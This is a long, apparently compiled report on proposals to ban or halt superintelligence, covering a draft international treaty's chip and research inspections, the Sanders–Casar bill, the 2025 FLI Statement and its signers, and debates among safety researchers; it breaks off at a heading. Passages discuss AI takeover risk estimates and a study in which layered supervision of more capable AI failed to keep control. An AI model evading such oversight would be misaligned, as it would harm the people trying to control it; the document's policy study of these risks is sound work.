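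Members would have 120 days to locate and register every chip cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. To find the clusters, governments would check sales records and electricity use, interview technicians and draw on their intelligence services. After the initial registration, members would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

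Inspectors would also monitor chip factories. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips and ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

**Checking what the chips do.** Inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference, which means running a model that is already trained. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could answer customers' questions but could not train a large model. Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. The authors hope that future chips will allow remote monitoring and deactivation, but they doubt that current chips are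 secure enough. If inspectors could not determine what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn it off.

Companies can also improve AI by finding better algorithms, without using more computation. The draft would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose systems, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would prohibit some of this research and allow the rest under supervision. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited part. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations.

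A member suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order a challenge inspection, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Countries outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions first. If one of them kept working towards superintelligence, members could disrupt the project.

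### Weak points and the authors' replies

The 16-chip limit is far smaller than any cluster the authors are confident could be found. They say a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and they think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. By the arithmetic above, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit on new models in under twelve days, and one of 100 chips in about four months.

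Scher and colleagues reply that anyone cheating would have to hide people as well as chips, since engineers or suppliers might report the project. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A single small breach might also do little damage. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden run slightly over the limit would produce nothing very new unless algorithms had improved.

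A halt that might last decades would need the research restrictions to work as well as the chip inspections, because algorithms improve quickly. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in about a week without asking permission.

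The restrictions on research seem to be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. The paper concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but finds no other way to prevent superintelligence. It argues that enforcement is possible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But it also estimates that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and it admits that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. In the United States, the restrictions could also conflict with the First Amendment. The paper's main precedent is the automatic secrecy of nuclear weapons research, whose constitutionality the courts have never settled.

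The draft also assumes that existing models cannot do much AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues thought this was still true in August 2025, but warned that once it stopped being true, inspectors would have to monitor what people do with finished models, which is more invasive and perhaps impossible. By September 2026, Sanders and Casar were asserting in a press release (*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, in the Orlando Advocate) that AI models can automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, a treaty signed now would need stronger controls than the draft's.

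Some countries may refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They expect the two powers to have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country and suppress the remaining projects. Their closest model, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues say even one such failure would be too many for a halt on AI. That is an argument for using force against a holdout if sanctions fail, and it makes the earlier paper's low rating for war look optimistic.

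The agreement would be harder to enforce against its two leading members, China and the United States. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so under the draft's wording either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly allows for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort and giving both all the information the technical body collects. Refusing an inspection would make the other country suspicious, but the agreement would then probably collapse, because no higher authority could force either country to comply.

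Governments could also abuse their powers at home, since they would be tracking researchers and gathering AI hardware into supervised sites. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the present course worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company could leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control as safeguards.

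The draft is vaguest about how the halt would end. It suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and agreed on which methods worked. It would also want strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to resume development carefully. It gives no measurement for deciding when these conditions have been met. It argues that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can shorten it later. It says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

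These conditions are hard to reconcile with MIRI's view that success with weak systems proves little about strong ones. During the halt, researchers could test their methods only on old models and small new ones, so any success would be with weak systems. The monitored project would at least let developers advance in small steps, but someone would still have to decide when to take the dangerous step.

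### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be an ordinary national law and would not need China's agreement. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text.

The sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence narrowed their definition of the term before unveiling it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill as unveiled covered AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An AI that only equalled people would have been illegal under the earlier wording, but under the later one it would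 be illegal only if it could destroy or disempower humanity, which both versions forbid in similar terms.

The bill would also pause work on less powerful systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The bill's threshold is ten times MIRI's limit for new models, and the imaginary company with 1,000 H100s could train for almost four months before reaching it. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

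The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Nobody would have to show that alignment was solved, so it could end much sooner than MIRI's halt. A president could shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and asking for weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

After the pause, companies would need the department's approval to deploy advanced models. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that the department could also order a dangerous system taken offline or made inoperative. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorization to operate.

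The bill relies on diplomacy and export controls to limit development in other countries. It would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, but the American pause would take effect without them. If Scher and colleagues are right about China, a pause of much more than six months would end the United States' lead, and development would continue elsewhere unless the diplomacy worked.

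Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Both versions are still in committee. Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Their win improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but the sponsors will have to introduce it again because unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. President Trump could also veto it. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

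Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal and published the results on 9 September. Temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently banning superintelligence was favoured by 68% and opposed by 25%. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. Common Dreams, which reported the figures, did not print the exact question or say who had paid for the poll. The sponsors had not yet introduced the bill, so respondents were judging a description of it.

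Support for a ban was lower when voters could choose safety standards instead. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) covers a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June that asked them to choose between two policies. When the choice was between required safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban, according to the institute's web page *The AI Safety Majority*. When the only alternative to a temporary ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

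Both polls can be right, since a voter who prefers safety standards to a ban could still support a pause until the standards exist. MIRI's proposed halt is closer to the ban that only 21% chose, because it would continue after governments had written their rules.

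## The scientists who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, eleven months before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The statement calls for a ban but had no bill or treaty attached. FLI listed Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell first among the signers. The text is one sentence long, and its signers disagree about what it asks for.

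### One sentence and two conditions

The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They do not say who should impose it, or whether national laws would be enough without a treaty.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defines superintelligence in an introductory paragraph, outside the sentence that people sign. Under that definition, an AI has to outperform all humans "significantly" and on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but FLI gives no way to measure either condition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's press release, defined the term more loosely, as AI capable of outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". An AI that beat every human at only two thirds of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the Statement's.

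"Development" covers more than release, so a company could break the ban by training a system it never meant to sell. It is harder to say when work on an ordinary model becomes work on superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who signed, takes the ban to cover any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. One of his readers also signed but wanted the ban to start earlier, at AGI, arguing that nobody can tell which developments would lead to AGI and no further, because the owner of a human-level AI could make it superhuman by adding hardware to run it faster or run many copies.

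The statement calls for a ban "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Governments could keep the ban even then, and the signatories have not promised to support lifting it. People who hope to have superintelligence one day can therefore sign the same statement as people who never want it.

The first condition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Agreeing that developers *will* do it safely is more demanding than agreeing that somebody could, because scientists would have to judge an actual project and the people running it. FLI does not say how broad the consensus must be or which scientists count. Researchers at the AI companies have a financial interest in the answer, but many of them are among the people who know the systems best.

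The second condition is "strong public buy-in", but FLI does not say which country's public it means or how to measure support. One person who had signed the May 2023 statement on extinction said they would happily have signed this one if it had stopped after the first condition. They listed smallpox vaccination, seatbelts and unleaded petrol as good things that many people had opposed. Someone else replied that the condition does not require a referendum, only some way for humanity to have a say. Even under that reading, a safe and useful technology could stay banned because people disliked it.

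FLI released a poll of Americans alongside the Statement. According to Hardin, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% figure does not show this, since a person can want AI companies regulated and still want their country to build superintelligence first. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for the Statement, though more than a third of respondents did not agree.

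### Who signed

Signatures rose so quickly on the first day that news reports gave different counts. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call to ban superintelligence development* reported more than 1,500, and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* more than 2,000. FLI published the later totals on the Statement's website and in a newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

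| Date | Signatures | Who reported the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 October 2025, first reports | More than 1,000 | The Decoder |
| 22 October 2025, evening | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Later in October | 32,214 | Mowshowitz |
| End of October 2025 | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Undated, after October 2025 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute |

The total of 71,390 includes 5,000 signatures from a petition by Ekō, an online campaign group. It is about 10% higher than at the end of October 2025.

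Anyone can sign, so these numbers show how far the Statement spread but are little evidence of what experts think. The named signers are more informative about that. The Future of Life Institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names on its open letters. These checks help establish that a signer exists, but they do not test the signer's knowledge of AI.

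| Group | Named signers |
| --- | --- |
| AI researchers | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin |
| AI company executives | Emad Mostaque, Peng Zhang |
| Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | FLI says researchers from all four signed, but names none |
| Scholars in other fields | Physicists Frank Wilczek and John C. Mather, economist Daron Acemoğlu |
| Politics and national security | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Mike Mullen, Mary Robinson |
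| Religion | Paolo Benanti, Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim |
| Business and the arts | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Stephen Fry, Prince Harry |

Yao and Zhang both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang used to be president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Their support shows that concern about superintelligence extends beyond the West, though they cannot commit the Chinese government to a ban.

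In its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. Tegmark has said they had different reasons for signing. Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon worried that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders saw an affront to human dignity. Politicians would find such a coalition hard to ignore, but its members might want very different laws.

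Far less is public about the signers from inside the leading companies. FLI's newsletter does not name them, so it does not show how many signed, how senior they were or whether they worked on safety. Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that he had invited the chief executive of every US frontier company to sign and that none did.

He also wrote that someone at one of the top companies would have signed but feared the effect on his career. Tegmark invited people in that position to email him a promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did too. If six employees each set that number at five, all six could sign together without anyone going first.

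An OpenAI employee replied that anyone there who wanted to sign should do so, and that they did not expect signing to harm anyone's career. As far as they knew, colleagues who had signed a petition for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, had faced no pushback. The employee would not sign because they disagreed with the Statement, thinking a prohibition would lead companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which they considered terrible for safety. Another commenter suspected that FLI's announcement email, which urged people to take the future "back from Big Tech", had put off undecided employees of large technology companies.

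### What Bengio, Russell and Hinton meant by signing

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, also signed FLI's March 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months. The prohibition in the 2025 Statement is stricter than that pause because it has no end date, but it doesn't restrict models that fall short of superintelligence. When he signed the Statement, Bengio said that frontier systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years, without mentioning the earlier pause.

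His comment includes the phrase "To safely advance toward superintelligence", so he apparently accepts that humanity might build it eventually. He wants scientists to work out first how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone uses it maliciously, which is a higher standard than many technologies meet. He also wants the public to have a much stronger say.

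Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also signed both texts. In 2025 he called the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology whose developers say it could well cause human extinction, and denied that he was asking for a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. His description is compatible with the word "prohibition", since drug regulators forbid companies to sell any medicine they have not shown to be safe, and most people would call that a safety standard. But the Statement also requires broad scientific consensus and strong public support, which drug approval does not, so it asks for more than Russell's description suggests.

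Russell's position seems to have changed little. The 2023 letter called for developers to write safety protocols during the pause. Russell still wants safety measures to come first, though he now demands this for a system that is further from being built.

Hinton's position changed most. He was working at Google in March 2023 and did not sign the pause letter. After leaving that spring, he told Reuters that a pause was unrealistic. He was then the first signatory listed on the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned of extinction but proposed no remedy. In October 2025 he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

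FLI's press release includes comments from Bengio and Russell but none from Hinton, so it doesn't give his reasons for signing. He may have become more hopeful that governments could stop AI development, or he may have found it easier to support a ban on a future system than a pause in current work, especially since the Statement sets no date and describes no means of enforcement.

Other signers went further than all three. The actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" to pursue superintelligence, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary". Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants a halt on general-purpose AI, would have written a different text but signed to avoid splitting over small differences. A signature therefore shows that a person opposes building superintelligence now, but not whether they want a safety standard, a permanent ban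 or a halt that starts much sooner.

Journalists added to the confusion by describing the demand differently. Nolan's Fortune article, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs* (2025), described it as a ban until the technology is reliably safe and controllable, which is close to the text. But SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described it as a call to suspend work on AGI, which would stop developers much earlier.

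### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that scientists could not learn whether superintelligence was safe without building at least large parts of it, and that under a ban only an institution with special permission could do that work. According to the Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, Ball expected a group of governments to run this institution, which would give control of the most powerful technology ever made to those who already control armies and police forces. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Mowshowitz reports that Ball also said any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

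The draft treaty MIRI published the following month lends considerable support to Ball's argument, since it would give two governments control over AI research and leave any later development to a single project.

Mowshowitz answered that Ball left people only a choice between building superintelligence about as soon as it became possible and accepting a global authority with almost unchecked power. He pointed out that the first option would not feel nice to sign either. He thought other arrangements were possible, and that people did not have to agree on one before saying they opposed rushing ahead. Scott Alexander also defended first establishing that many people care and then working out a plan. He asked Ball why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing.

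Ball then narrowed his objection, telling Alexander that he would have stayed silent if the signers had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". He was troubled by a ban that would last until someone proved superintelligence safe, because he did not see how research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed. He had assumed that FLI added the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would really have kept quiet about a permanent ban.

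Mowshowitz is right that a person can oppose a race without having a treaty ready. He also concedes that nobody could ever strictly prove a superintelligence safe, and wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he does not describe the third option he believes in, so whoever writes the law would still have to answer Ball's question. The law would have to permit somebody to test the dangerous systems and give somebody else the power to stop everyone who lacked permission. One LessWrong commenter suggested relying on shared norms instead, as biologists did when they paused some DNA experiments in 1975. That seems unlikely to work on companies whose stated goal is to build superintelligence.

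Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz noted that Krishnan had also said he did not expect even AGI any time soon, in which case the ban would have almost no effect for years. That reply does not apply to Ball, who told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years at over 80%, maybe 90%.

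Ball does not expect superintelligence to be very dangerous. In a November 2025 debate with Tegmark, he put the chance that AI systems would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90% without government regulation. Both figures appear in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

The case for a global authority depends heavily on these estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that it would remove the danger completely but add one percentage point to the chance of a lasting tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. It would then add a hundred times as much risk as it removed on Ball's estimate, but remove at least ninety times as much as it added on Tegmark's. Ball named tyranny as his worst fear and thought that licensing AI would make it more likely.

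Tegmark supported his figure with a calculation he and three MIT graduate students had made. They studied a method of control in which people supervise an AI slightly more capable than themselves, which then supervises a more capable one, and so on. In their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time. This result is a reason to doubt this popular method, but the chance of disaster also depends on what other methods researchers find and whether companies go ahead without them.

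### Why FLI left the terms undefined

In the debate, Ball said that a ban has to become a statute that defines what it forbids. He described an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning, and was speeding up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would be dangerous, but many definitions of superintelligence would prohibit it.

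Tegmark replied that FLI had left the wording vague on purpose. In his LessWrong post he compared the Statement to early demands for a law against child pornography, when people first agreed that they needed some kind of ban and experts later defined "child" and "pornography". He had made the same argument online about child labour, and Ball had answered that child labour restrictions are much easier to put into practice.

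The comparison works as a defence of signing the Statement, because a campaigner does not need to draft a statute, and Sanders and Casar changed their own definition before introducing their bill. It is less convincing as a prediction that lawyers will sort out the details. Legislators could argue about whether childhood ends at 16 or 18 and still agree about nearly every case, but people who argue about how to define superintelligence may disagree about whether the next model is allowed.

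Tegmark then suggested avoiding the definition by creating a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies would have to convince its independent experts that a powerful system would not cause certain harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. His model was nuclear power, where, he said, a company cannot start building a reactor until it has calculated that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. He would be content to start by requiring only a good quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the US government.

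Ball doubted that regulators could do this for a general-purpose system. Aviation authorities check many specific facts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. He did not know what the equivalent facts would be for an AI that can do almost anything. He also thought the regulator's powers would expand, because people whose jobs or businesses were threatened by a useful and harmless model would press officials to block it.

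Ball thought the companies would hold back a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, would have held it back too if they had known. He wrongly said that the drug had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The FDA had refused to approve it, and most of the affected births were in other countries. The real history supports his argument better, because a regulator that demanded evidence in advance spared the United States most of the harm.

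The two men were closer on regulation than on the Statement. Ball accepted that lawsuits after the fact cannot deal with the most extreme risks, and said he might support a call for companies to give guarantees based on tests of their models. He also remarked, fairly, that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself. Tegmark's proposal of an FDA for AI is closer to Russell's reading of the Statement than to its wording, because the agency could approve a superintelligence on the word of a few experts, without the broad consensus or public support that the Statement requires.

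### Tegmark's two camps

In the same LessWrong post, Tegmark divided the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", because somebody will build it anyway and it should be their own company or country. Camp B does not want to race at all. Members of both camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Tegmark thought the 2025 Statement "conveniently separates the two groups". He wrote that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B binding safety standards. He wanted politicians to learn the difference, because they often asked him only whether he was for or against AI.

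Some readers welcomed the distinction. One said that people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it first had been passing as allies, though their plans would have very different results. The person who reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, belonged to Camp A, and no longer really thought of themselves as an effective altruist.

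Others complained that Tegmark was encouraging factions. One reader agreed that he had found a real disagreement but thought the title pushed people to pick a side instead of examining a particular belief and perhaps changing their minds. The reader also pointed out that Camp B lumps together people who never want superintelligence and people who want to wait until it is safe. Several commenters replied that the two groups want the same thing for now and can argue about the rest once a moratorium exists. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post written in response, calls the framing counterproductive and proposes a different division.

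Another commenter suggested grouping people by what they think is possible. Some think the race is almost impossible to stop, so they work on making superintelligence safe. Others think superintelligence is almost impossible to build safely during a race, so they try to stop the race. A third group is unsure and wants to support both efforts. This led to another argument, because one participant thought almost nobody belonged to the third group and that most who claimed to were in practice helping the race.

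The replies to Tegmark's post suggest that the Statement does not separate the camps as neatly as he hoped. The OpenAI employee who refused to sign wanted thoughtful regulation and objected to the vague wording. The reader who disliked the public buy-in clause fully accepted the first condition. Neither had argued for a race, but Tegmark's test puts them in the same camp as someone who had. One commenter was annoyed that Tegmark did not seem to understand positions like theirs. They wanted a serious attempt at global coordination, and safety research in case that failed, but they thought a relatively responsible company should not stop on its own.

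## Whether safety researchers inside AI companies should back a ban in public

Some people who work on safety at AI companies would prefer a ban to the present race but do not say so in public. In a 2025 LessWrong essay, *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau argued that these people should say so. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind replied in the comments.

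When companies began publishing responsible scaling policies, which describe the precautions they will take as their models improve, one critic wrote that many safety researchers praised the policies in public while believing in private that all progress towards AGI should stop. People who did ask for a stop then heard that they were a small minority.

### What the two authors asked for

Under Bagiński and Buteau's Plan A, the world would agree not to build dangerous superintelligence, at least until people knew how to do it safely. Plan B was to make the race a little less dangerous from the inside. They did not ask anyone to resign. An employee could keep working on Plan B, and even want their own company to win, as long as they said publicly that Plan A would be better. A blog post, a comment or a remark on a podcast would do, if it made clear to colleagues that the employee preferred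 a ban.

Their main argument concerned common knowledge, and they compared the situation to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases rabbits gets nothing, so each settles for a rabbit unless confident that the other will cooperate. Similarly, researchers who would all prefer an agreement may keep racing because nobody has heard the others say so. The argument used nuclear arms control as a precedent. The United States did not disarm alone, and it stayed ready to build more warheads, but people also made clear that they wanted a deal.

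They also worried about how the job changes people. Somebody who joins a company to improve it makes one compromise after another, each sensible at the time, and may end up staying only because a worse person would take the job. They suggested that anyone considering such a job first imagine having quit with regret, or having stopped pushing for change, and ask how surprising that would be. Outsiders can't tell a sincere reformer from someone who wants interesting work and a good salary, but a public statement made at some personal sacrifice would help them do so.

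Buteau described private conversations in which friends at AI companies told him they would lose face with colleagues, and perhaps lose their jobs, if they backed a ban in public. He replied that it is more loyal to ask for a rule that binds every company than to ask an employer to accept a burden its rivals avoid. His argument is sound, and in his account a friend accepts it but says colleagues would ignore the logic and react to the tone of the request.

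The essay also asked influential employees to press their companies to promise not to punish people who speak out, and to say so publicly if the companies refuse. It asked everyone else who worries about extinction to praise employees who speak out and to be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who join a company and stay silent.

One reader called the last request an attempted threat. Buteau answered that he was only describing whom he respected. If someone at a conference takes all the pizza while others are queuing, people think less of that person without threatening anybody. Another reader feared that such a norm would pressure people to make statements more extreme than their views. The norm could then make statements less informative, when it was meant to do the opposite, because a statement tells an outsider less about its author's beliefs if the author would have lost friends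 by staying silent. Bagiński and Buteau had a stronger case when they asked companies to protect employees who speak, because that would let people on either side of the question be honest.

### Replies from company employees

An OpenAI researcher wrote that racing to superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it from killing everybody seemed "really bad", and that he wished the world could coordinate to avoid it. Readers praised this as the kind of statement the essay advocated. They read it as a call to stop now, because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. But someone who opposes every government ban could agree with the statement, and so could someone who expects developers to solve alignment with time to spare.

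Another OpenAI employee thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but called the chance of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades "tiny". This person felt good about speeding up OpenAI's progress and would oppose a ban or pause on AGI, partly because it would deprive people of the benefits and create a compute overhang, but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. This employee was therefore outside the audience of Bagiński and Buteau, who were writing for people who privately preferred a ban to the race.

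An Anthropic employee called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and thought that stopping all progress in AI capability for the next few decades would be a substantial improvement. They were about 70% confident of this, or 80% if the moratorium began later, but much less confident if it didn't cover improvements in hardware and algorithms. They would rather see AI developed five to ten times more slowly, with the option of a pause.

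This person nevertheless worked on making Anthropic's models more capable. They thought the work was probably good overall because it gave Anthropic in particular more influence, though they considered the acceleration a downside. They would probably have quit if many people at other companies had felt the same way, but they stayed because they did not believe any significant group elsewhere was reasoning like this. They said they regularly expressed these views inside Anthropic with few social repercussions, but expected that doing so would be harder elsewhere.

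The defence depends on what people at rival companies would do. The Anthropic employee could be wrong about that if those people are silent for the same reason, which is the problem the essay describes. Speaking publicly, as this employee did, is one way to find out. The claim that Anthropic's influence outweighs the acceleration is harder to check because it requires a comparison with a world in which Anthropic is weaker.

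### The exchange between Neel Nanda and Nate Soares

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, rejected the essay's advice for himself. He thought a ban might be nice in theory but was not remotely feasible politically, and that governments would probably implement one badly. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one more likely to happen. He also did not think alignment was so hard that every plan within the current approach to AI was doomed. The Internet Governance Project raises a similar objection about feasibility in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), arguing that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply.

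He expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy people at his company and make his work there harder. He wrote that anyone who considered a ban the most important goal had little reason to work at an AI company, and that those who preferred gradual improvements could be giving up influence by speaking publicly.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied that people who follow AI, especially policymakers, are unsure whether the race and its dangers are real. He said they look to company researchers for a sign, but the researchers stay quiet to keep their influence. The world then fails to respond, which seems to confirm the researchers' belief that it never would. Soares thought his argument held whether or not a ban was feasible. He expected officials who understood the danger to act a little more sensibly in many ways, even if they never agreed to stop.

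Soares also distinguished between saying that AI is risky and saying "please shut everyone down including me". A company can use the first statement to ask for money or permission to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The second is what one would expect from people who keep building AI only because others do, and Soares said several elected officials had noticed its absence, though he did not name them.

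Nanda doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when Geoffrey Hinton was already saying such things and the heads of the companies were not. He would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, had been willing to say them. Soares thought twelve respected people inside one company could be enough to change what colleagues felt able to say, and that the company's leaders might eventually follow.

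This brought the two men close to agreement. Nanda supported trying to change opinion inside companies, but recommended doing so through memos and internal discussion, with real examples of AI behaving in frightening ways. He warned that a clumsy attempt could do harm, and he did not make the work a priority. Soares accepted that for a researcher without a public profile, an honest effort inside the company was probably even better than a public statement.

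They still disagreed about people who do have a public profile. Nanda said that large companies let staff give interviews on the understanding that they will not cause embarrassing headlines. Communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts. An employee who ignored these conditions would probably lose permission to speak to the media, and might be fired only if they kept giving interviews against instructions. Nanda thought this was normal for a cautious company, but said he was sad that people might draw wrong conclusions from his own recent podcast interview if they took it as his full opinion.

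Soares found this much more troubling because listeners who hear cheerful researchers discussing technical progress conclude that the scientists have the danger under control. He suggested that researchers make a friendly aside at the beginning or end of an interview, like the Roman senator Cato, who is said to have closed his speeches by calling for the destruction of Carthage. He did not want them to turn every interview into a two-hour attack on their employer. In his view, a company that silenced people for this was using their research to make the race look responsible. He thought employees should challenge the first warning they received and, if the company stood by it, leave and say why.

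Nanda answered that in a large company's bureaucracy, the person who approves interviews is there to avoid bad publicity and has no say in how the company trains its models. A timid media policy, he argued, therefore reveals little about whether a safety researcher can influence engineers or senior managers. He also doubted that a mass resignation would take away the companies' excuse for continuing, because much ordinary work on getting models to follow instructions could pass for alignment research to a policymaker, and most of the people doing it would stay.

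A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind had once agreed with Nanda but now sided with Soares. This person remembered being afraid to speak publicly at OpenAI, often for no definite reason. They had come to think that most people in such organizations react to what they expect others to think, so a few who speak plainly can change a great deal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites another former OpenAI employee, who gave a more concrete reason for caution. Policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, this person said, and that affected which projects people were willing to start.

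### What evidence could settle

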